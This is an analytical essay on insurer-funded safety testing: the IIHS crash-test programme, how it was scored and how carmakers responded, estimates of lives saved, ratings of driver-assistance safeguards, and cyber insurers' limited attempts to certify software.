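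The justices split five to four on the automatic belts. The majority thought NHTSA had overlooked inertia. People who wear belts occasionally must fasten an ordinary one each time, but an automatic belt, once attached, stays in use until somebody detaches it. Between 20% and 50% of motorists wore belts at least sometimes, so the majority thought automatic belts might well increase use. The four dissenters found the agency's explanation adequate and thought a new administration could weigh the evidence differently.

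The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA to reconsider. NHTSA could cancel the requirement again if it gave better reasons, though the ruling made that hard to do. IIHS's timeline records that the Court ruled in favour of insurers' efforts to get airbags into cars, which overstates their victory. The rule that followed phased in automatic protection for all new cars over four years from September 1986, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, but still didn't require airbags. Insurers challenged that version in court too.

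Airbags won out over automatic belts partly because buyers trusted them more, and by the early 1990s they helped to sell cars. But passenger airbags also injured and killed some children and small adults. General Motors had warned of this at a federal meeting in 1969, where it described a bag throwing back a dummy the size of a six-year-old with lethal force. Haddon had been right to caution against introducing airbags prematurely. Insurers later worked with carmakers on safer designs and on getting children into the back seat.

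### Why insurers wanted a law

Auto insurers had only weak private ways to encourage airbags. Nationwide gave a discount, but State Farm refused to until it had claims records to justify one. NHTSA's lawyers pointed out in court that State Farm wanted the government to act on a benefit that the company would not yet price. State Farm replied that it expected lower losses but could not say how much lower. That was a fair answer, but it shows a limit of insurance pricing. Insurers need claims data to set a discount, and they could not get much while so few cars had airbags.

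A discount would also have depended on buyers choosing safer cars, and carmakers doubted that buyers would pay for safety. Ford had advertised safety features in 1956 and lost ground to Chevrolet, which many in the industry took as proof that safety does not sell. A federal rule avoided this problem by binding every carmaker at once. In 1982, insurers and IIHS also supported an unsuccessful bill to give carmakers a $300 tax credit for each car with airbags.

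UL could lose business to compulsory standards, and it had advised against a compulsory standard for television sets. IIHS sold nothing to carmakers, so a federal standard took no business from it and gave its research more influence.

Insurers stood to gain financially from safer cars, but their gains did not always match the benefits to the public. Car buyers paid for stronger bumpers, while insurers kept the initial savings on repairs, at least until competition lowered premiums. Insurers therefore had reason to ask for protection that cost more than it saved, and the rear bumper seems to be an example. When someone dies, an insurer pays no more than the policy limit, which may be far less than the family's loss, so claims costs alone would lead it to do too little to prevent deaths.

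That makes it harder to explain State Farm's lawsuit by money alone. Haddon's influence clearly mattered, and insurers also wanted a better public image. A trade article, PropertyCasualty360's *Insurers Don't Get Enough Credit for Saving Lives With Safety Research* (2009), credits IIHS with saving hundreds of thousands of lives and notes that fewer Americans died on the roads in 2008 than when the institute began. Seat belt laws, better roads and better medical care also reduced deaths, so the decline is weak evidence of how much IIHS contributed. Concern for reputation could also hold an insurer back, as it may have when Allstate's chairman declined to challenge a popular president.

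Years of conflict with carmakers had shown that IIHS did not work for them, and also that it could exaggerate, as it did about fragile cars. By the early 1990s the two sides had less to fight about. Carmakers had found that airbags attracted customers, so a published test result might now influence carmakers without a federal rule. In 1992 IIHS opened its Vehicle Research Center in Ruckersville, Virginia, where it began rating new cars in crash tests in 1995.

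## Crash-test ratings since 1995 and their effect on cars

Carmakers can keep selling a car that IIHS rates badly, and some have. The Chevrolet Blazer earned a "poor" in the institute's first crash test, and that rating applies to the models built from 1995 to 2004 (IIHS, 2026). Most makers, however, changed their designs. When the ratings began in 1995, about half of the cars tested got one of the two lowest grades. Since the 2013 model year, virtually all have got the highest.

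### From the dealer's lot to a grade

IIHS tests only some of the models on sale. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2017), it favours the best-selling midsize cars and SUVs and usually leaves out expensive niche models and anything over 5,000 pounds, though manufacturers can nominate vehicles. IIHS buys its test cars from dealers so that manufacturers can't supply strengthened ones. According to IIHS's *About our tests*, a manufacturer that wants a test outside the regular schedule must reimburse IIHS for the price of the car. In Jalopnik's *How Your Car Gets Crash Tested*, IIHS research chief David Zuby explained that its buyers look for a particular set of options and try to avoid black cars with black interiors because they film badly.

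In the oldest test, now called moderate overlap front, 40% of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 mph. The barrier has an aluminium honeycomb face that crumples on impact. The forces resemble those in an off-centre collision between two cars of equal weight, each going just under 40 mph. A belted dummy the size of an average man sits in the driver's seat. Since 2022 a second dummy, the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old, has sat behind the driver.

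Engineers then measure how far the front of the car has pushed into the cabin. They read sensors in the dummy's head, neck, chest, legs and feet to estimate the risk of injury. They also study how the dummy moved, using high-speed film and the marks that greasepaint on its head and legs left on whatever it hit. The movement matters because people differ from the dummy in size and posture, so a near miss for the dummy could be an injury for someone taller.

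Every car starts with a good rating and loses it by collecting demerits. IIHS's *Moderate Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation* (2006) gives the scale for the original version of the test, in which a component rated good adds no demerits:

| Component | Demerits if acceptable | If marginal | If poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Head and neck | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Structure | 2 | 6 | 10 |
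| Restraints and dummy movement | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Each leg and foot | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A car with 3 or fewer demerits is rated good, 4 to 9 acceptable, 10 to 15 marginal and 16 or more poor. A car with a marginal left leg score and acceptable dummy movement has 3 demerits and is still rated good. If its structure is also only acceptable, it has 5 and drops to acceptable. A poor chest score adds 20 demerits, so the car is rated poor however well it does elsewhere.

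The weights reflect IIHS's judgement about which injuries kill people, which it sometimes revises. In February 2024 it changed the scoring of the updated test after rating nearly 90 vehicles, and 13 of them got a different overall grade. IIHS (2024) said it had not wanted to delay the programme, because it was already certain that better rear seat belts would save lives. That is a reasonable defence, but it would not have helped a maker that had designed a car around the first version.

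Buyers can compare frontal ratings only between cars of similar weight. A heavier car hits the barrier with more energy, so its test is harsher. On the road, it will usually protect its driver better than a lighter car with the same grade.

### Where IIHS tests go beyond federal ones

NHTSA sets the legal minimum for new cars and also publishes comparative ratings through the New Car Assessment Program. In the frontal test, the full width of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 35 mph. Because the whole front end shares the load, it crushes less and the car stops more abruptly, which is a hard test of belts and airbags. In an offset crash, only part of the front end has to absorb the crash energy, so the cabin is more likely to give way. By the 1990s most cars did well in the federal test, but about half did badly in the first IIHS offset test, which revealed a weakness the federal test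 had missed.

The side test filled a similar gap. The federal test's moving barrier dated from the early 1980s, when most vehicles were cars, so its front end was lower than the dummies' heads. In 2003 IIHS introduced a barrier with the height and shape of an SUV's front end, along with dummies the size of small women, who are more likely to suffer head injuries in side crashes. IIHS added a roof test in 2009. To earn a good grade, a roof had to bear four times the vehicle's weight before it crushed by five inches. The updated federal rule published that year required a strength that IIHS would have graded marginal.

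NHTSA's tests also cover things the institute's do not. In 2010 the agency added a test in which a car slides sideways into a pole, and its full-width frontal crash is still tougher on seat belts than the institute's frontal tests. IIHS, however, can address a new hazard without writing a regulation. In October 2026 it published crash-avoidance ratings for cargo vans and heavy pickups, which are exempt from many federal standards for passenger vehicles. IIHS (2026) reported that marginal and poor grades were common.

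### Why carmakers respond to a grade

According to IIHS, carmakers respond to the ratings because they know buyers look them up. Fortune (2024) reported that carmakers follow the ratings closely and often change their vehicles to comply.

The institute's low-speed bumper tests give some support to this explanation. The repair bills outraged the public, according to Jalopnik's *Here's How IIHS Crash Tests Have Evolved Over Almost 30 Years*, but buyers did not switch to cars with better bumpers as they had to cars that did well in high-speed crashes. Manufacturers therefore did little, and IIHS moved on to other tests. If carmakers had been responding only to the threat of bad publicity from IIHS, they should have fixed the bumpers too.

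Since 2005 IIHS has also given awards, Top Safety Pick and later Top Safety Pick+, to vehicles that do well across several tests. A maker can advertise an award more easily than a row of grades, and IIHS can tighten the conditions. For 2026, IIHS required a good rating in the updated moderate overlap test for either award; an acceptable rating had previously been enough for Top Safety Pick. Kia's 2027 Telluride earned Top Safety Pick+ in September 2026, but only for vehicles built after June. Earlier ones had headlights rated marginal and later ones have headlights rated good, according to IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026). The marginal headlights were already legal, so the award is the most likely reason for the change.

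IIHS has also combined ratings with negotiation. In 2013 it began rating automatic emergency braking, then a rare option. It later joined NHTSA in announcing a pledge by ten carmakers to make the feature standard. The pledge grew to cover 20 carmakers, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have finished the last stage, which covered heavier pickups and vans. The feature halves the rate of police-reported front-to-rear crashes, according to IIHS (2025).

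### How fast the grades rose

| Test and year of introduction | Early results | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap front, 1995 | About half marginal or poor | Virtually all good from model year 2013 |
| Head restraints, 1995 | 3% good, 82% poor | Almost all good by 2022 |
| Side, 2003 | About 20% good | About 90% good by model year 2012 |
| Roof strength, 2009 | Few good | Virtually all good by 2022 |
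| Driver-side small overlap, 2012 | 2 of 11 good | Two-thirds of 2017 models good |
| Passenger-side small overlap, 2017 | 10 of 13 good | Most good within a few years |

The early figures are rough because IIHS often starts with a single class of vehicle. The 11 cars tested in 2012 were all midsize luxury or near-luxury models. Some of the later figures also partly reflect federal rules. A standard that took effect in September 2010 ensured that nearly all new head restraints would earn a good rating, and a stricter roof rule was phased in between 2013 and 2017.

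Once nearly every car gets the top grade, a test no longer helps buyers choose, so IIHS retires it or makes it harder. The 2021 side test uses a barrier that is 27% heavier than the old one and moves at 37 mph instead of 31, giving it 82% more energy. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* reported that only one of the first 20 vehicles earned a good rating. The next year, IIHS added a back-seat dummy to the moderate overlap test, and two of 15 small SUVs earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers*. Automakers had improved protection for drivers over decades but had not extended all of those improvements to the back seat.

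Carmakers responded fastest to a 2024 update of the automatic braking test. Three of the first ten vehicles passed. In a later round, less than a year after the launch, 22 of 30 passed, according to Cars.com's *Automakers Respond Quickly to New IIHS Front Crash-Prevention Test*. The two groups contained different vehicles, so the comparison overstates or understates the change by an unknown amount. Still, a carmaker can probably improve sensors and software sooner than it can redesign a body shell, which usually has to wait for a new model.

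### The small overlap test and the passenger's side

By about 2010 the moderate overlap test had achieved most of its purpose, but people were still dying in frontal crashes in cars with good ratings. IIHS investigated those crashes and found that the impact often missed the car's main crush structures, which lie in the middle half of the front end. When only a corner hits a tree or another car, the force goes into the wheel, the suspension and the wall in front of the driver's feet.

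In 2012 IIHS began a test to reproduce this kind of crash, which nobody had been grading. A quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid five-foot-tall barrier at 40 mph. Most of the expensive cars tested first did badly. Claims Journal (2012) reported that of 11 luxury and near-luxury models, the Acura TL and Volvo S60 were rated good and the Infiniti G acceptable. The other eight were rated marginal or poor, with the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and Audi A4 among the poor.

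Over the next four years, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. Most often they strengthened the cabin by using a different material or adding a few millimetres of thickness. Many also lengthened the side airbags. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front*, Kia strengthened the Forte's cabin for 2015, lengthened its side airbags for 2017 and changed its structure again in cars built after March 2017.

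IIHS had tested only the driver's side, because every car has a driver and many carry no front passenger. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014. In IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), the engineer Becky Mueller reported the results of her team's passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings.

| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
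|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

In the passenger-side test, the barrier pushed the RAV4's structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver-side test, and the door came open. In the Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. When engineers removed the bumper covers, they could see that the structure of both vehicles differed from one side to the other. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical but also had much more damage on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker metal only on the side IIHS had been testing.

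Some of the gaps between the two sides have innocent explanations. The brackets that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's footwell, so a car is never quite symmetrical. The differences in the Tucson and CR-V were small enough to be due to chance. The Encore's structure did equally well on both sides, but the passenger dummy's head slid between two airbags.

None of this explains the RAV4's poor result, but a further check helps to. Mueller's team also ran the older moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both would have earned a good rating. The makers sold their cars around the world, and in countries where people drive on the left, the driver sits on that side and testers hit it. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test. Of the two crashes, the RAV4's passenger side did badly only in the one that nobody had been testing there.

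Toyota had not cheated, unlike Federal Pacific Electric with its circuit breakers. The driver-side rating was accurate, and Zuby said that IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if doing so would improve more vehicles sooner. But a company that pays for each reinforcement has a reason to put it where a tester will measure it. A rating is therefore good evidence about the tested crash. It is weaker evidence about similar crashes, and becomes weaker still as carmakers learn the test.

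IIHS warned in 2016 that it might start rating the passenger's side, and it began doing so in October 2017. It also made a good or acceptable passenger-side grade a condition of its 2018 Top Safety Pick+ award. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, and none had a marginal or poor structure, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). Mueller thought some manufacturers had clearly been "paying attention" to the warning, and noted that many of the cars had better passenger airbags. Some of the airbag work may also have been aimed at a test the government was considering. And since these were cars instead of small SUVs, a few had probably protected the two sides more equally even before the warning. The Mazda 6's structure still intruded nine inches on the passenger's side, compared with five on the driver's.

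IIHS made the correction five years after its first driver-side test, but only 16 months after Mueller's results. By contrast, building codes still applied UL's tunnel test to foam insulation about four decades after UL's own engineers had shown that the scores could be misleading. IIHS didn't have to persuade code committees, and it collected no fees from carmakers that it could lose by showing that cars it rated good were weaker on one side.

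IIHS now relies on carmakers for some of its data. To let more vehicles compete for the 2018 award, it accepted video and measurements from carmakers' own passenger-side tests, provided the model had a good driver-side rating, and ran occasional audits. Under IIHS's *Verified Manufacturer Tests* (2024), the tests a carmaker may submit depend on whether IIHS has rated an earlier version of the car. UL made a similar change when it began to accept manufacturers' test data. Relying on this data is less risky for IIHS because it can buy the finished car from a dealer and crash it.

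### Counting the lives saved

In June 2026, Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan estimated in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* that vehicle improvements made in response to five IIHS tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. All three work for IIHS, and Nolan is its chief operating officer.

They compared the deaths that occurred with those they would have expected if the share of good-rated cars on the road had never risen. First they worked out how much lower the death rate was in good-rated cars:

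*E* = 1 − (deaths per registered car rated good) / (deaths per registered car with any lower rating)

If *F* people died in a given year, and the share of good-rated cars had risen from *g*₀ to *g*, then

lives saved = *F* × *E* × (*g* − *g*₀) / (1 − *E* × *g*)

Suppose 1,000 people died in side crashes in a year when 80% of cars were good-rated, up from 20%, and good-rated cars had half the death rate of the rest. There would have been 1,667 deaths if no cars had been good-rated and 1,500 if the share had stayed at 20%, so the rise to 80% saved 500 lives.

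Seat belt use was lower in the worse-rated cars, so the authors calculated *E* separately for people with and without belts.

| Test | Estimated lives saved | *E*, belted | *E*, unbelted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap front | 24,920 | 19% | 44% |
| Side | 18,224 | 47% | 58% |
| Driver-side small overlap | 3,592 | 20% | 25% |
| Roof strength | 1,432 | 19% | 36% |
| Passenger-side small overlap | 185 | 3% | 16% |

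The paper valued the lives at $538 billion, using the Department of Transportation's yearly estimates of what society would pay to prevent one death. Those estimates rose from $2.7 million in 1999 to $13.7 million in 2024. Varying them by 40% gave a range of $323 billion to $753 billion. The paper put the benefit at nearly 900 times the $600 million that insurers had contributed to IIHS and HLDI.

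The calculation assumes that without IIHS, cars would have made no progress on these tests for a quarter of a century, which is hard to believe. Federal rules on side impacts and roofs became stricter during those years, and NHTSA's own ratings were also encouraging makers to improve. To reduce the overlap, the researchers counted only cars with front airbags, and from the 2008 model year only those that also had side airbags and electronic stability control, which helps to prevent skids. They also cite the timing of the improvements. Federal side-impact ratings began in 1997, yet only about a fifth of cars did well in the IIHS side test of 2003, and about 90% were rated good in it by the time the government added its pole test to the federal ratings.

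The timing argument is fairly strong for the side test, but it can't show what makers would have done on their own. NHTSA faced the same difficulty in 2024, when Kahane and Simons estimated that half a century of safety improvements had saved 40,348 lives in 2019, about half of them through seat belts. Except for the earliest years of the federal ratings, they credited no testing programme with saving lives, because they had already counted the improvements makers introduced at the same time. Adding the IIHS figure to theirs would therefore count many of the same people twice.

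The formula is proportional to the rise in good ratings, so the estimate of lives saved depends on how much of that rise IIHS caused. If a third of the rise would have happened without IIHS, it saved about 32,000 lives. If nine-tenths would have, it saved about 4,800, worth about $54 billion, still 90 times what insurers paid.

Differences in belt use can also distort the results, because the study divides both belted and unbelted deaths by all registered cars. Suppose two groups of cars are equally safe, but 10% of people in the good-rated group ride unbelted and 20% in the other. The second group will have twice as many unbelted deaths per car, so good ratings will appear to halve them. The error for belted people is smaller and makes good ratings look less effective. In all five tests, *E* is higher for unbelted people, who make up 56% of the lives saved. Some of that gap may be real,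 since a strong cabin and a good airbag could matter more to someone without a belt, but the results would look much the same if part of it came from differences in belt use.

Earlier IIHS research is a useful check because it adjusted for differences such as drivers' age and sex and vehicle weight. It fits the side-test figures well. Teoh and Lund found in 2011 that drivers of good-rated cars were 70% less likely to die in a side crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The 2026 estimates are somewhat lower, as expected, because they compare good-rated cars with all others, including those rated acceptable.

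The 2026 study's driver-side small overlap figures look too high. Teoh and Monfort found in 2023 that a good rating reduced a driver's risk of death in a frontal crash by 12% compared with a poor rating, and that an acceptable rating reduced it by 11%. Comparing good-rated cars with all lower-rated cars should therefore give a reduction of less than 12%, but the 2026 study's figures are 20% and 25%. Using 12% instead would lower the estimate of 3,592 lives saved to below 2,000.

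More than half of the total comes from the moderate overlap test, where the earlier evidence is least precise. Farmer found in 2005 that in head-on crashes between similar vehicles, the driver of the good-rated one had 74% lower odds of dying, with a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 91%. A later analysis of 14 years of crashes put the reduction in risk at 46%. Across all crashes between such vehicles, Farmer's estimate was 34%, and the interval included zero. So the ratings very probably identify safer cars, but this evidence is much too imprecise to support a figure as exact as 24,920.

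Schumacher and colleagues did not count improvements to models that IIHS never rated, or the effects of its headlight and braking tests. They also chose the lowest of their five totals, the highest of which was 55,149. These choices are signs of care, though all five totals used the same assumption about what would have happened without IIHS.

The 900-to-1 ratio includes what insurers paid for the tests but omits most of the cost, which car buyers paid for stronger steel and extra airbags. If those had added $100 to the price of each of 15 million new cars a year, buyers would have paid $39 billion over 26 years. The ratio would then fall to about 14 to 1, which would still be an excellent result for a safety programme.

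The case for the ratings as a public good is far stronger than the case for them as an investment by insurers. Most of the $538 billion is the value people put on staying alive, which no car insurer would have had to pay. An insurer saves only the claim, and it can end up paying more for someone who survives with severe injuries than for someone who dies. Even ignoring any savings on lesser injuries, insurers would have recovered their $600 million if each of the 48,352 deaths prevented had saved them about $12,400 on average. This seems likely, though competition may have forced them to pass much of the saving on to drivers.

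### Rating cars that partly drive themselves

In March 2024 IIHS applied its four grades to partial automation, meaning systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covered 14 systems from nine brands and rated only one acceptable, Teammate in the Lexus LS. Two, in the GMC Sierra and the Nissan Ariya, were marginal, and the other 11, including both of Tesla's, were poor.

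The grades measure how well a system keeps the driver involved and prevents misuse, not how well it drives. To test this, IIHS employees covered the monitoring camera, looked down, or held a phone-sized foam block in both hands. Within 10 seconds after the driver stops paying attention, a system should give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light. Before 20 seconds, it should add a third or begin to slow the car. If the driver still hasn't responded after 35 seconds, the system should be slowing the car, and should then call for help and stay off for the rest of the trip.

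Teammate gave its alerts after four seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. The two Genesis systems and the second Lexus system took no emergency action when a driver ignored repeated warnings. Only General Motors' Super Cruise met every emergency requirement, and no system met every requirement for monitoring the driver. Many systems also worked while the driver was unbelted or had switched off automatic braking.

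IIHS president David Harkey pointed out that at least one system did well in each category, so solutions already existed, and some makers might need only a software update. Tesla's results did not reflect the update in its December 2023 recall, because the software tested was older. Harkey said NHTSA should do more to set standards for these systems.

The evidence behind these grades is weaker than for the crash tests. IIHS introduced its side test to prevent a known kind of death, and could later check whether good-rated cars had fewer such deaths. It had found little evidence that partial automation improves safety, and nobody has yet shown that cars with better safeguards crash less. The requirements are based on research into attention and on the judgement of the people who wrote them.

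IIHS has also put less pressure on makers to comply. In February 2026 its *Test protocols and technical information* still listed the original March 2024 version of the procedure. IIHS did not make the safeguards a condition of its 2026 awards, and the table of grades it published with the September 2026 awards had no column for them. Tesla's Model Y won a Top Safety Pick+ in that round. A maker with a poor system could still advertise the institute's highest award, and a buyer who relied on that award would not learn how well the car keeps its driver's attention.

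For driverless cars, IIHS has studied crash records instead of issuing grades. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Per mile, the Waymo cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people report to the police, and ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. Companies must tell the government about minor bumps that human drivers often don't report, so to make the comparison fair, the researchers read the accounts of the driverless cars' incidents and decided which ones a reasonable person would have reported. They concluded that this method can't continue as the number of driverless cars grows, and called for better national data on crashes and mileage.

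## Cyber insurance and the attempts at a testing laboratory for software

When cyber insurers began covering losses from attacks on computer systems, they had no records comparable to those of auto insurers. A car crash usually leaves a police report and an insurance claim, and HLDI has compiled such claims by make and model since the 1970s. Few victims of cyberattacks had to report them, and most had reasons not to. Cyber insurers wanted to reduce losses as much as fire and auto insurers did, so their experience is a fair test of whether UL and IIHS are typical or are remembered because they succeeded.

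In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to help the cyber insurance market grow. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, officials and companies hoped insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked, then use discounts to spread them, as they had with sprinklers. Insurers also renewed policies every year, so they could update their requirements much faster than a regulator could.

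### How the market grew

*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) dates stand-alone cyber policies to about 2000. In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to tell residents when someone had stolen their personal data, and many of those notified sued. A 2015 survey found that a breached company spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people. Insurers began with data breaches partly because these were the only incidents with much public data. They later covered other attacks, including ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

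By 2020 at least four million US firms had cyber insurance, twice as many as in 2016, and worldwide premiums have since reached about $16 billion a year, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

The first cyber policies were very profitable. Daniel Woods of the cyber insurer Coalition says in Team Cymru's *Coalition's Daniel Woods on the attorney-client privilege tactic shaping every IR investigation* that the loss ratio in the late 1990s was 10%, so claims took 10 cents of each dollar of premium. Halving claims would have saved an insurer 5 cents per dollar, which would not pay for much inspection. Some insurers' ratios reportedly passed 130% during the worst of the ransomware attacks, when halving claims would have saved 65 cents. Insurers therefore had little financial reason to work on preventing claims until their losses were severe.

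### What insurers could see of a client's security

Most insurers judged clients by a questionnaire, with questions such as whether the company encrypted its data or used multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company could truthfully answer yes to both and still have badly configured encryption and old accounts that needed only a password. Some questions were hard to answer accurately. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) gives the example of annual spending on IT security, which many budgets don't separate from other IT spending.

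A technical inspection would have revealed more, but few insurers had the expertise to do one. Brokers and clients also wanted quick, unobtrusive checks and could take their business elsewhere. Most insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a client that spent more on security got no discount for it.

Trout, who works for AIUC, replies that even crude premiums rise as a company does more business, which discourages excessive risk-taking. That is true, but a premium based on revenue gives the company no reason to fix a vulnerable server.

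### UL's own standard for software

An alternative was to test the software before anyone bought it, as UL had done with lamps and switches. UL tried this in April 2016, when it launched the Cybersecurity Assurance Program for network-connected products, using a new series of standards called UL 2900. According to Security Systems News' *UL launches Cybersecurity Assurance Program*, UL developed the standards with the Department of Homeland Security and the White House.

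UL's testers checked a product for malware, known vulnerabilities and weaknesses in its code, then tried to break into it. UL's 2018 presentation also lists fuzzing (feeding a program malformed data to see whether it fails) and a review of how the maker manages risk. UL (2016) offered the programme to makers who wanted help assessing their products and to buyers who wanted safer ones.

The general standard, UL 2900-1, became an American national standard in July 2017, according to SecurityInformed. The parts for particular industries progressed more slowly. Synopsys' *What is UL 2900* lists the ones for industrial control systems and for security and fire alarms as outlines that UL had not developed into full standards.

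UL 2900 doesn't seem to have gained the insurer backing that made UL's electrical listings valuable. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* lists 12 kinds of security measure that cyber insurers commonly require, including MFA, tested backups and staff training. Using certified software is not on the list. The closest measures are replacing outdated systems and managing supplier risks.

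Certification also suits software less well than lamps. After UL approved a lamp, its inspectors had to check that the factory kept making the same one. Every copy of a program is identical, but the maker changes the program with each update, and attackers keep finding flaws in the version that passed. A test for known vulnerabilities is therefore already going out of date when the certificate is issued.

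### The Cyber Independent Testing Lab

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who had run a grant programme for the Defense Department, and his wife Sarah, a former National Security Agency mathematician, set up the non-profit Cyber Independent Testing Lab to score software. UL partly inspired them, according to The Intercept's *A Famed Hacker Is Grading Thousands of Programs and May Revolutionize Software* (2016). But the lab's methods were closer to those of IIHS, because it produced comparative scores that would help someone choose between web browsers, for instance. According to Fortune (2016), the scores could change how some of the largest software companies worked if they caught on.

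There is little sign that they did. The lab's clearest influence was on Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, which it helped to write the Digital Standard, a set of criteria for connected devices. Fortune (2017) quoted Peiter Zatko's complaint that the makers of such devices had not "been caring" about software safety. In December 2024, Consumer Reports' *Comment on CISA's "Product Security Bad Practices" Document* (2024) noted that the organisation had been calling for many of the same basic measures since 2017.

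The lab's stated purpose was to advise software consumers, and unlike IIHS, it had no group of insurers committed to funding it for decades. It also had no equivalent of crash records. IIHS could show that drivers of good-rated cars died less often, but to show that high-scoring software led to fewer break-ins, the Zatkos would have needed to know which programs attackers had used to get into thousands of companies.

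### Cyber Catalyst

Insurers assessed products jointly in Cyber Catalyst, a scheme the insurance broker Marsh launched in 2019. Eight insurers took part, including Allianz, AXA XL, Beazley, Munich Re and Zurich North America. Marsh's *Cyber Catalyst General FAQ* says that together they wrote a substantial share of the world's cyber premiums, which then totaled about $5.5 billion. Grzadkowska's *Marsh releases “first of its kind” program* says Microsoft was a technical adviser.

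Makers of security products applied, and the insurers designated the products they considered effective. They chose 17 of more than 150 in the first round, according to Claims Journal's *17 Cybersecurity Products the Cyber Insurance Industry Says Are Worthwhile* (2019). The designation had no grades, and a maker could advertise that its product had received it.

The designation gave buyers little financial reason to choose those products. Forrester's *Cyber Catalyst Brings Minimal Value To Businesses* pointed out that the scheme was meant to lower premiums for companies that used the products, but nobody had said by how much. The insurers also assessed only products that companies buy to protect themselves, not the ordinary software that attackers break into.

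Insurance Journal (2021) reported a second list, with 15 providers, in January 2021. Marsh does not appear to have issued a third. By then ransomware had given insurers a more urgent reason to ask what their clients were doing about security.

### The case that cyber insurers did little for security

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, use this history to argue against relying on insurers to make AI safer. They contend that cyber insurers helped clients pay the costs of attacks and limit legal liability, but did little to prevent attacks. They point to premiums that barely reflect clients' security and a wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 that insurers had not foreseen. They also argue that insurers often don't know which of the security measures they require work.

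The way companies investigate break-ins helps explain why two decades of claims taught insurers so little. When a company discovers a break-in, it calls its insurer's hotline, where a law firm usually answers. The lawyers then bring in technical investigators from the insurer's approved list. An investigator's report could help people suing the company, but American law protects some communications with lawyers from disclosure in court, so lawyers direct the investigation in the hope of keeping its findings secret. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) gives this as one reason lawyers dominate the response to an attack.

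A written report on a breach can create legal risk, so some investigations end without one. Woods and colleagues interviewed 69 people, including 28 lawyers, 20 people in technical response and 16 in insurance. One lawyer used to get a written report in about three-quarters of cases but, after a court ruling about a breach at Capital One, went without one in more than three-quarters. Another participant described a long argument over whether a report could state that "the server was vulnerable". One of the largest US cyber insurers saw an investigator's report in fewer than 5% of claims.

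An insurer that doesn't know how the attackers got in can't tell which precaution would have stopped them. Every month, UL tabulated the defects its inspectors found, and it would have learned much less if lawyers had stopped them from writing those defects down. Some cyber underwriters complained about the missing reports, but most insurers accepted that lawyers kept findings out of writing, because this limited the cost of lawsuits.

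The interviews are good evidence of what lawyers do, but they don't independently confirm Schwarcz and Wolff's argument, because both were among the four researchers. They also don't measure how many later attacks a written report would have prevented. Insurers did improve the response to attacks, especially for small firms with no plan of their own, which got experienced help quickly and often at about 30% below the usual price. Woods and colleagues suggest that insurers could at least ask for written reports on minor incidents, since few of those lead to lawsuits.

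### What changed after the ransomware losses

Insurers doubled or tripled many clients' premiums after the ransomware claims. They also began to agree on which security measures to require, especially MFA and software that monitors individual computers for signs of an attack. Trout adds that insurers now scan clients' systems continuously for weaknesses and get information from cloud providers, so they depend less on the annual questionnaire. This is the best reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, because it shows that insurers could impose requirements once they had a strong enough reason.

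Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* places this success earlier and credits insurers' worries in the 2010s with making MFA standard. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose contributors include several insurers, is more critical, arguing that firmer minimum requirements might have spread MFA much earlier and reduced the ransomware losses. CSIS goes further than either and says that underwriters' demands determined what corporate security looked like in practice. Yet it also says that the market never developed a way to verify what clients were doing, which means the demands may have changed what clients wrote on their forms more than how they secured their computers.

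Research on whether the required measures work is encouraging but limited. Marsh McLennan (2023) compared clients' questionnaire answers with their claims:

| Measure | Reported difference in the chance of an incident |
|---|---|
| Automated hardening (applying secure settings to servers and other systems) | Nearly 6 times less likely |
| Fixing serious vulnerabilities within seven days | 2 times less likely |
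| MFA for all remote logins, administrators and sensitive data | 1.4 times less likely |

If 14 in 100 companies without full MFA were successfully attacked, about 10 in 100 with it were. MFA was one of the three measures that insurers recommended most often, and hardening was not, so insurers may have been concentrating on the wrong measures. But companies that harden their servers are probably careful in other ways too, and the study relied on what companies reported about themselves. Marsh McLennan also brokers cyber insurance, so it has an interest in showing that the usual requirements work.

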